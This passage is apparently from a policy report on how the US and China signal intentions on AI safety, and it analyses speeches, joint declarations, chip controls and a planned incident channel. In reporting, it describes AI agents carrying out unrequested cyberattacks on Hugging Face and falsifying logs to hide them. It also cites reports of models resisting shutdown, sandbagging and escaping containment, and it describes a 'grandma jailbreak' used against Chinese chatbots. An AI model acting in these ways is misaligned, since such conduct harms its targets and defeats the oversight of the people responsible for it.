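Different AI promises would therefore resemble different past pledges. A limit on the largest training runs would partly resemble the INF Treaty, if inspectors can get in. A promise not to pursue some line of research would be much closer to the Biological Weapons Convention, since a small team could break it in an ordinary laboratory. A promise not to copy a rival's models would be like the cyber pledge, because the victim might notice the copying but be unable to prove who ordered it. A promise never to use advanced AI for a first strike would be like China's nuclear pledge, because a rival would have nothing to observe until the promise was tested.

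Even the most visible of these limits would weaken with time. A banned missile has roughly the same range ten years later, but Daley points out that better algorithms could let a developer stay under a limit on computing power and still build the kind of system it was meant to prevent. A violation discovered late could also be hard to reverse. The Soviet Union could have destroyed a forbidden missile in front of inspectors in 1989, but a developer caught after finishing a forbidden training run might already have copied the model, and nobody could be sure that every copy had been deleted.

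## What Beijing and Washington have said and done on AI safety

Chinese and American leaders have seldom made promises about AI as specific as a promise to scrap a class of missile. They have mostly described dangers, recommended rules to the world and criticised each other. A foreign analyst can compare their speeches with what their regulators, ministries and companies have done at home. The comparison is fair only if the analyst asks of both governments who spoke, to whom, and what the government was doing at the time.

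### What Chinese officials have said, and to whom

MIRI's memo on promising signals from China is a convenient collection of Chinese statements, with thirteen entries in its October 2026 edition. Eight cover statements by officials or documents the government issued or signed, one covers China's AI safety institute, and four cover individual scholars. Three of those four feature Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who has signed a call to pause giant AI experiments. His statements show that Chinese scientists can discuss fears of extinction in public, but he does not set policy.

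In seven of the eight official entries, the main audience was foreign. China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council in July 2023 that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". That October, the Foreign Ministry's Global AI Governance Initiative supported UN discussions about a new international institution to govern AI. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. He said China was ready to help draw up robust rules under the UN.

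Zhang had already called in 2023 for preventing risks "beyond human control", so Xi's similar sentence in July 2026 was new mainly because of his rank. China's preference for the UN was also not new. The UN suits China, which has a Security Council veto and many partners among developing countries.

Immediately after the line about human control, in a passage that MIRI does not quote, Xi called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI (*Full text*, 2026). American listeners would have recognised this as a complaint about export controls. Safety was the second of his four points. The first was openness and innovation, and he urged countries to seize a "rare, historic opportunity". He said that they must keep refining measures to prevent loss of control, but he never suggested that anyone should slow down. He compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop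 "with both speed and stability".

The speech's most concrete promises were to developing countries. Over five years, China would provide 5,000 training places, set up AI application centres with six regional groups, and help 30 countries use its AI weather-warning system. Xi also announced that the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier, had been set up in Shanghai. Outsiders can check whether China delivers, but delivery would be evidence that China wants influence and goodwill, which a government planning to beat the United States to advanced AI would also want.

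The eighth official entry is the third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, released on 14 September 2026 by TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI. MIRI added it to the memo after the July edition. TC260 wrote that AI had shown a "self-accelerating trend" towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, and that its speed and direction might exceed human control. TC260 listed deception and disobedience among the risks, and covered industry reports of models that had resisted shutdown, deliberately underperformed in tests or broken out of containment.

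These warnings are much more specific than anything in Xi's speech, and TC260 wrote them for the people who build and regulate AI in China. According to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), the framework also makes recommendations on technical safeguards and governance. These are not binding on companies, and the intended audience may include foreigners. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, examined an official expert's commentary on a safety framework from 2025. The expert wrote that the framework would "gain international trust" and help Chinese AI expand abroad.

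When Chinese leaders address their own officials, they put more weight on national strength. In a 2017 plan, the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. Colville notes that the plan put China's international status first among the benefits of AI, ahead of security and economic growth. The next year Xi told the Politburo that AI was a "strategic lever" in the global technology race. The emphasis has lasted. The State Council more recently set a target of 70% AI penetration in China's society and economy by 2027, and Xi praised the programme behind that target in July 2026.

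Beijing also raises AI safety in messages to domestic audiences. In a September 2026 article, the head of the Ministry of State Security called for China to speed up work on a system for managing AI security risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development*. Apparently in the same article, he accused "certain nations" of using their lead in AI to obstruct innovation elsewhere, as The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reports. The ministry's main job is to guard against foreign enemies, so he may have been thinking more of American AI than of runaway Chinese systems.

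### Chinese institutions, companies and models

In February 2025, China founded the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. CnAISDA's leaders include Yi Zeng, the policy scholar Xue Lan and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. MIRI notes that all three have expressed concern that superhuman AI could be deadly. But CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, not a regulator that can block a release. Its staff, computing power and access to unreleased models would give foreign analysts better evidence of the government's priorities than its leaders' reputations.

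Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering most kinds of chatbot to the public. On paper, this is stricter than anything the American government required of chatbots at the time. But a large part of the purpose is political censorship. Colville reports that his group's tests repeatedly found Chinese models suppressing speech that the Communist Party considers sensitive. The rules show that Beijing can delay a release, but not that it would do so because a model might escape control.

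Seventeen Chinese developers also signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, which included testing their models for dangerous behaviour. One of them was DeepSeek, whose R1 model drew worldwide attention the following month. About a year later, Colville's group tested R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Both gave instructions for making fentanyl, anthrax and explosives when the testers used the "grandma jailbreak", an old trick in which the user asks the chatbot to recite the instructions as a grandmother's bedtime story.

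Colville's group jailbroke DeepSeek's R1 in about five minutes. He contrasts this with tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which some unnamed models took up to seven hours to jailbreak. OpenAI closed the group's accounts after a single jailbreak prompt. DeepSeek's own technical papers reported a jailbreaking rate up to three times that of equivalent models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek said a "risk control system" had dealt with the problem, but the group had tested R1 on the company's website, where that system was presumably running.

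The comparison is informal because Colville does not report how many attempts failed. Newer models have also replaced the ones he tested. The tests concern misuse by people, which is a separate problem from AI escaping control. A company could also keep a promise to test its models and still release one with weak safeguards, so the results are better evidence that Chinese safeguards were poor in 2025 than that the companies broke their promises.

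Colville wrote partly in response to an opinion article in *Nature* that argued that China leads the world in AI governance and that other countries should join WAICO. He asks why China's heavily regulated AI industry was behind the barely regulated American one on a basic safety measure. In his view, Chinese authorities put strategy first when it conflicts with safety. His main example is publishing a model's weights, which lets anyone download the model and remove its safeguards. Chinese companies and industry associations had known about the danger for some time but, when he wrote, had offered no concrete solution.

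Colville predicted that China would not reverse its policy on open models, because in November 2025 Xi had promised more open-source cooperation. That prediction held at least until July 2026, when Xi again urged countries to encourage open source. Releasing a model openly makes it easier to misuse, but it also makes it harder for China to hide how advanced that model is, because American researchers can download it and measure what it can do.

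Colville also worries about local officials, who have a long record of sacrificing safety to meet the central government's targets. He cites the self-driving company Hello Auto, which planned to have 70,000 vehicles on Chinese roads by 2027. A co-founder said that safety was a priority and that China already had standards for such cars, yet one of the company's test vehicles ran over two pedestrians. One accident is weak evidence of how China would handle its most powerful models. But even if Beijing's leaders are sincere when they make a promise, keeping it depends on provinces and companies that may have other incentives.

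Recent investment decisions suggest that China wants to keep strong AI developers under domestic control. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese technology news, reports that in May the state semiconductor fund was negotiating to lead a $45 billion financing round for DeepSeek. It would be the fund's first public investment in a Chinese developer of large language models. In April, China blocked the American company Meta from buying Manus, which makes AI agents. A state shareholder could push DeepSeek to go faster, but it could also make the company slow down if the government ever agreed to a limit.

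### What American officials have said

The official American position changed with the presidency. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. The following month Vice President JD Vance told foreign leaders in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies.

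Vance, Kratsios, Zhang, Ding and Xi were all speaking to foreign audiences. So the two governments differed most sharply in what they told the rest of the world, where China asked for global rules and the United States refused them. They were more alike in what they told their own people, since both promised to lead.

By the summer of 2026, the American refusal to accept UN rules no longer ruled out talks with Beijing, and a government can hold both positions without contradiction. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, describes plans for an AI dialogue in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American delegation, although it also mentions a report that the dialogue would not take place.

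On 8 September, while those plans were still uncertain, Bessent said at a public event, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Taken literally, this left open what the United States would do if China were willing to pause. It could also have been an excuse, since a government with no intention of pausing could say the same thing. Bessent named no terms on which the United States would pause, so Chinese officials had no offer to test.

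Five days later, Trump said that America was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. He blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated fears. But the Hong Kong news service etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國外交部：散播人工智能威脅敘事不符合任何一方利益* (2026) reports that he also said the United States could put up guardrails. He did not say what the guardrails would be or whether they would slow anything down.

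Trump's remark about winning fits the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. Bessent's fits the stag hunt better, because he explained America's behaviour by how China was expected to behave. Chinese officials who heard both remarks could not tell which one described American policy.

Some critics think American officials have misread China from the start. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the fear of losing back to China's 2017 plan, which American technology and defence circles noticed immediately. It argues that the idea of a race may rest on basic misconceptions about China's priorities, and that this idea has damaged regulation and international cooperation. The plan states an ambition to lead, but a country could lead the world in factory robots and medical software without trying to be the first to build superintelligence, so the plan alone doesn't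 show that China is in the race Trump described.

### American conduct that went further than the speeches

In June 2026 the Trump administration's actions on AI were more cautious than its language. In an executive order, it called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine top AI models for up to 30 days before release, and it said that the order did not create a licensing system. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

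Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*, says the Anthropic withdrawal lasted twenty days. Keeping a leading American company's best products off the market for that long is a considerable sacrifice for a government that thinks it is in a race. The withdrawal also weakens one part of Colville's comparison, because he was writing when the United States had little or no regulation of AI, and six months later its government was pulling models from sale.

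Chinese officials had reason to be less impressed. Export controls exist to keep technology away from foreigners, so the withdrawal could look to them like an effort to protect an American advantage. Early access to new models would also appeal to a government that wanted to use them for espionage or war. Before the September exchange, Bloomberg had reported that Chinese officials feared Anthropic's Mythos model could become a weapon against their country. To reassure them, the United States would have had to explain what it was testing for, but The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

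Some Americans thought the order was too weak. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the order to require tests for risks such as cyber attacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect its own position.

Neither government's conduct was consistently more or less cautious than its words. Trump talked about winning, but his officials held back models. Chinese companies published powerful models whose safeguards anyone could remove, even though Xi talked about human control. An analyst who read only the speeches would have overestimated Chinese safeguards in 2025 and underestimated American oversight in 2026.

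### Amodei's essay and Beijing's reply

By late August 2026, Trump and Xi were due to meet in Washington on 24 September, and officials hoped to discuss AI before then. On 30 August, Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, set conditions for those talks. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) says the account often signals official thinking. The account demanded that the United States first prove that its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. It also wanted all participants to decide together how to distinguish real security threats from ordinary technological competition.

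The post accused Washington of having "repeatedly retreated" from its duty to guard security boundaries around AI. The complaint was that America regulated AI too little, and its main target was Anthropic. It was also a convenient condition, because China could use it to refuse serious talks without saying it opposed them. Since the post came from a social media account rather than a ministry, Beijing could drop the condition without embarrassment.

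In early September, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy American models through distillation. China's commerce ministry replied on 9 September that distillation was a normal technical and commercial practice. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry called the accusations further evidence that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony".

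On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for developers to slow the rate at which they improve AI. His reasons were that AI had started to accelerate its own development and that a large group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyber attacks nobody had asked for, some of them against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

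His plan aimed to slow progress without halting training. It had three steps, which he said need not happen strictly in order. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to check whether it was keeping its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

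The proposal also contained a policy towards China. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes Amodei as saying that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible" to give themselves "breathing room". A country that is a year ahead can spend six months on safety and still be in front. To protect the lead, he wanted the United States to withhold powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and prevent smuggling. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked for action against remote access, meaning Chinese companies' use of data centres outside China.

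Amodei therefore asked China to cooperate eventually on the pace of AI development and asked Washington to hold China back in the meantime. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, described the difficulty from Beijing's side, asking what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States wanted it while restricting China's access to computing power.

On 14 September, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied to reporters with a warning that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" served no one's interest, according to the English version in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). An English reader could easily conclude that Guo had dismissed fears about AI itself.

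The Chinese text makes that less likely. In *外交部：散播威胁叙事只会干扰AI全球治理进程*, CCTV journalists 朱 and 王 (2026) report that Guo criticised people who "spread all kinds of threat narratives". They say the question was about American AI companies' claims that Chinese AI threatened the United States. *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*, from the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, also uses the phrase "threat narratives", but describes a broader question that covered both the calls for a slowdown and the claim about China. If that description is right, Guo responded to the claim about China but not to the calls for a slowdown.

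The next day, when asked about warnings from the American AI industry, Guo called for countries to "promptly strengthen safeguards" to stop AI from getting out of control. According to PTI, he added that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, and he drew attention to TC260's new framework. TC260, a Chinese standards body, had published the framework's warning about recursive self-improvement on Monday, the same day that the Foreign Ministry criticised threat narratives.

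| What Amodei argued | How Beijing responded |
|---|---|
| AI may escape human control | Guo and TC260 both acknowledged the danger |
| A Chinese lead would be dangerous | Guo criticised "threat narratives" |
| The United States should keep chips from China | State media attacked this as containment |
| Governments should coordinate | Guo agreed, but wanted the UN to play the main role |
| Developers should slow down | Guo neither accepted nor rejected it |
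| Outside evaluators should work inside AI companies | Guo did not address it, though Yuyuantantian had demanded audit rules for American companies |

Chinese state media were harsher than Guo. In an editorial on 13 September, Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real purpose was to preserve American dominance. NDTV quotes the same editorial as warning that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". So even this hostile editorial accepted that loss of control is a risk, and used it to argue for including China.

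The newspaper also interviewed three Chinese researchers. Stan reports that one of them, Xiang Ligang, accused Amodei of seeking China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Another, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. MIRI's memo lists Xiao as a supporter of cooperation between China and the US on existential risks. She could want the two countries to work together on safety and still suspect an American company's motives.

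Stan also quotes the commerce ministry as calling the essay "further proof" of American technological hegemony. The quotation closely resembles the ministry's 9 September statement on distillation, issued three days before the essay appeared, so the ministry was probably referring to the American accusations of copying. If so, Beijing's official response to Amodei was milder than Stan's article suggests.

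In the United States, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported a slower pace within a day, Parekh reports, though Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had already argued against slowing down. Trump's comment about winning came the day after the essay. Neither government had taken up the call for a slowdown, and each could point to the other as the reason. Bessent had said that China wouldn't pause, and Chinese state media said that the real aim was to contain China.

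Amodei was not speaking for the American government, and his company's sales depended partly on the rules he recommended, so a Chinese analyst could not treat his call for restraint as an American offer. His request for chip controls was a better guide to American policy, because Washington already had such controls and was about to add more.

### The November chip rule

Two months later, the United States moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips. The American law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that, from 19 November, these chips need a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Until then, Chinese developers could rent Nvidia chips in other countries without importing any.

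The rule could slow Chinese AI considerably. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all overseas access. That estimate came from unnamed sources, and a company that opposes the rule has reason to stress the damage. The effect also depends on how many licences American officials grant.

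American officials had been tightening chip controls for years, so the timing does not show that Amodei's essay caused the rule. But Washington had adopted a measure he wanted against China while leaving the pace of American development to the companies. The rule costs American chipmakers some sales, but a government determined to win would gladly accept that loss, and so would one that wanted time to make its own AI safe. Chinese officials would need to see what the United States did with the extra time before they could tell which motive it had.

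## Joint AI statements, from Bletchley to Shenzhen

A government chooses its own words in a speech, but in a joint statement it must agree to wording that other governments will also accept, or refuse to sign. Between 2023 and early 2026, the United States and China each had to decide whether to support at least eight international texts on AI.

### Who signed and who refused

| Text | Date | United States | China |
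|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action on military AI, The Hague | February 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Political declaration on military AI | 2023 | Yes, as its author | No |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministerial statement | May 2024 | Yes | No |
| Blueprint for action on military AI, Seoul | September 2024 | Yes | No |
| Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | February 2025 | No | Yes |
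| Pathways to action on military AI, A Coruña | February 2026 | No | No |
| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | Yes | Yes |

At the first global summit on AI safety, hosted by Britain, 28 countries and the European Union agreed in the Bletchley Declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They resolved to study the risks together, but none promised to delay a model or admit inspectors. Six months later in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU, but not China, went a little further and agreed to work on thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe.

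In Paris, about sixty countries signed, including China, while the United States and Britain refused. The American vice president had just warned the summit against heavy regulation, whereas the British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity and paid too little attention to national security. A year later in New Delhi, more than eighty countries signed, including all three. That declaration relied on voluntary initiatives and contained no concrete commitments. The same American administration that had refused in Paris signed it while still rejecting global governance of AI, probably more because the text committed it to little than because it had changed its mind.

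Suppose, with invented numbers, that 98% of sincere governments and 95% of insincere ones would sign a text as mild as New Delhi's. A signature then raises a receiver's belief that a government is sincere from 30% to just under 31%. A refusal lowers it to about 15%, because insincere governments are two and a half times as likely to refuse. But to interpret a refusal, the receiver also has to know the reason for it. In Paris, one government found the text too demanding and another thought it did too little about security, but a list of signatories doesn't show this difference.

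The Seoul blueprint on military AI of September 2024 included a clause on keeping human control over the use of nuclear weapons. About sixty countries endorsed the blueprint. China did not, but two months later Xi accepted a very similar sentence in a meeting with President Biden. China's earlier decision therefore did not necessarily mean that it wanted to keep open the option of automating nuclear decisions. It may have disliked the forum or some other clause, or Xi may have wanted to save the concession for a summit.

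In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a conference in A Coruña endorsed the next military text. By then the United States had also dropped out. The Dutch defence minister described the governments' position as a prisoner's dilemma. American support for the 2024 blueprint had been a poor guide to what a different president would do, a small example of the type shift problem.

### What the companies did after Seoul

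The Seoul summit also produced promises from AI companies, and outsiders can check some of them. Sixteen companies, later twenty, promised that before the Paris summit they would publish frameworks for handling severe risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025. The three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, were not among them, but neither were France's Mistral or South Korea's Samsung. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks that year against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%.

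Sixty percent of the companies kept the easy promise, though some did so late and the documents left out a good deal. Keeping the promise to hold back a dangerous model would cost real money. Each company judges for itself whether a model has crossed its threshold, so when no model is held back, outsiders can't tell whether none was dangerous enough or the company ignored one that was.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

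American and Chinese officials held their governments' first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, but issued no joint text. According to the American readout (the government's published account), US officials raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. According to the Chinese readout, Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Each government left the other's complaint out of its readout. No second round took place before Biden left office.

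In Lima on 16 November 2024, the two presidents did agree on one sentence, which affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included it in their readouts, and *War on the Rocks*, an online strategy journal, quotes it in a 2026 article.

The sentence required little of either side, since even a government planning to race ahead in AI could sign it without changing its plans. The United States had already made the same commitment with Britain and France in 2022, and probably no government, however hostile, would want to let a machine decide whether to launch its nuclear weapons.

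The commitment also covers only the final decision. War on the Rocks points out that AI tools could still supply false warnings or push a leader towards more escalatory options. It reports that in the spring of 2026 the two countries came close to war over false intelligence produced by an AI system. Such a war would not have broken the commitment, because humans would still have made the decision to fight.

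Still, the sentence gave each government a public text that it knew the other had accepted. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, rivals fail to cooperate partly because each is unsure what beliefs the other attributes to it. The Lima sentence removed some of that doubt on one narrow point.

### Beijing and Washington, 2026

During Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the United States and China agreed to resume talks on AI. A Fudan University commentary (2026) credited the meeting with bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework". Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure what the newly announced channels would deliver.

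The talks began four months later, on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York. The American side proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI between the two countries (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*), apparently not counting the earlier talks in Geneva.

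Trump was saying something quite different in public. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On 24 September, the morning of his summit with Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also." A few hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. The two positions are compatible, because Xi did not ask anyone to slow down, but Trump's post did not suggest that Xi would talk about a responsibility to control AI.

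The two governments' written accounts of the outcome, published within a day of each other, matched much more closely. The American version is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes it next to the version from China's State Council. Under both versions, the two countries will hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a communication channel for incidents. The near-identical wording suggests that officials negotiated it, and neither side can easily deny having agreed to it.

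The American and Chinese statements differed in two small ways. The Americans expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese "in November 2026". The Americans also called the technology "super intelligence", or SI, the name Trump prefers. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said the two presidents had agreed to use this term instead of AI. The State Council's text used "AI" throughout, as did Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

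The name itself is unimportant, but this is a rare case in which anyone can check an American claim about what Xi had agreed to, and China's own documents didn't support it. Perhaps Xi only told Trump that Americans could call it whatever they liked. Either way, a foreign reader should hesitate to rely on one government's account of what the other promised.

The dialogue and the channel are confidence-building measures, voluntary and non-binding steps that reduce secrecy between rivals. According to War on the Rocks, they include no verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI. A government that meant to win the race could agree to both without giving anything up. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, suggests that Trump felt free to approve the talks because he was confident that America was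 ahead. If so, America might no longer be willing to talk once its lead narrowed.

### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, their third meeting that year, three days after Washington announced tighter limits on China's access to chips. The Chinese readout, published the same day, has one sentence on AI in its English version, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi said that the two countries "should strengthen communication and coordination" to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The only agreement in the readout is to map out an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

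The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report, noted that the United States had not yet published its own account. Instead, two American officials talked to journalists on 20 November. At a White House press conference, Trump said superintelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reported that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

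Bessent gave CNBC a more specific account. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Concern about misuse of AI, including by China | Objection to American restrictions |
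| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | SI dialogue, next exchange "by November"; channel for SI incidents; agreement to say "SI" | AI dialogue, next exchange "in November"; channel for AI incidents; AI must stay under human control |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Nothing in writing by the next day; "joint guardrails" (Trump, orally); humans in military decisions (Bessent, orally) | Xi said the two "should" coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control |

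Trump's remark deserves some weight because it went against his usual position, and he had refused new guardrails only eight weeks earlier. Xi had called for human control of AI in July, in September and again in Shenzhen, so American officials learned almost nothing from hearing it once more. But a string of technology outages had put Trump under pressure at home and had just led him to replace the White House's cyber director, so he had a reason to sound tougher on AI whether or not he had agreed anything with Xi. He also said at the same press conference that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

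Xi's government had its own reasons to stay friendly. An economist quoted in The Straits Times thought China urgently needed to stop further export controls and Trump was its best hope of doing so. Even a Chinese government with no interest in AI safety would have had good reason to include a cooperative sentence about it.

### The pledge that nobody wrote down

Bessent described the military pledge in three ways during one interview. He said first that it covered "any military decisions", then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and finally that no major operation "should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, while the last would allow that drone to fight on its own once a general had approved the campaign.

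VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, did not find the pledge in any written statement after the talks. The leaders of China, Russia and the United States did issue a joint declaration in Shenzhen that day, which reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither China nor the United States had explained how the pledge on military AI would work. No later text appears to have explained it by early December.

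The silence has at least two possible explanations. Xi may have agreed to the pledge but not wanted a written limit on his armed forces. Or he may have repeated his usual sentence about human control, and Bessent may have turned it into something more definite. The second seems more likely, because China was willing to put the nuclear version in writing in 2024 and could easily have added the word "military" to a readout that already mentioned human control. The confusion over "super intelligence" in September also supports this explanation. Bessent also had a motive to overstate the result, since he was presenting it as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip.

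If Xi did agree, the pledge would still be weak evidence of restraint. No country is known to want a machine to launch a major operation by itself, so sincere and insincere governments would both accept the narrowest version. A rival also could not tell whether a commander had weighed a decision or just approved the computer's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. American commanders would face the same pressure.

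### What the incident channel would need

The channel for AI incidents is more promising than the pledge because both governments have put it in writing and using it would be an observable act. Whether using it would tell the other side anything depends on details that were still missing in the autumn of 2026. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. An investor quoted in The Straits Times asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or a market crash, and who would staff the channel on each side.

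Until the two governments settle such questions, a quiet line could mean almost anything.

| What is missing | What silence might then mean |
|---|---|
| A definition of an incident | The two sides are counting different events |
| A threshold | The sender thought the event too small to mention |
| A duty on companies to report | The government never heard about it |
| Named technical staff | Nobody was able to assess the event and pass it on in time |

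Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the two governments could agree on a threshold for telling each other about serious incidents, each would need a domestic system that made the big AI developers report them. He thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Chan expected a higher bar, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. If one government used Triolo's standard and the other used Chan's, the first would seem to have far more accidents only because it reported more of them.

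With agreed rules, the channel could reveal something about a government's honesty. Suppose an open government reports 80% of qualifying incidents and a secretive one reports 30%. Chinese investigators trace four break-ins to American agents and find that the American government had already told them about three. An open government is about 5.4 times as likely to produce that result, so a Chinese official who initially put the chance that the American government is open at 30% should now put it at about 70%. The same calculation applies with the countries reversed. But it assumes that the reporting government doesn't know which incidents the other side has found. Otherwise, it could report only those.

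A government could also use the channel to lie. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and quoted by The Straits Times, asks how either government could assure the other that a break-in by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. An attacker would also say it was an accident, so to be convincing, the sender would have to do something an attacker would avoid, such as shutting the agents down at once or handing over technical evidence that the victim could use to repair the damage.

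Officials might also share false evidence in good faith. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs, according to VOA, and officials could pass such logs to Beijing without knowing they were false. This makes an AI channel harder to use than the Cold War hotline, where the caller knew what his own forces had done. Triolo adds that the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information, and the details that make a report believable are often the ones a company or an army least wants a rival to see.

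A government that reported its accidents faithfully might still be racing, because it would want to prevent an accidental war whatever it planned to do with its lead. A good record on the channel should therefore raise a rival's trust in the government's accident reports much more than its trust in a promise to slow down.

### Whether the November round took place

On 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports that he told CNBC in September he wanted to discuss protocols so that both sides could agree on the leading dangers.

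No published account confirms that officials held such a session. The Chinese readout of the summit does not mention one, and neither government appears to have announced one by early December. There is also no public sign that the incident channel is working.

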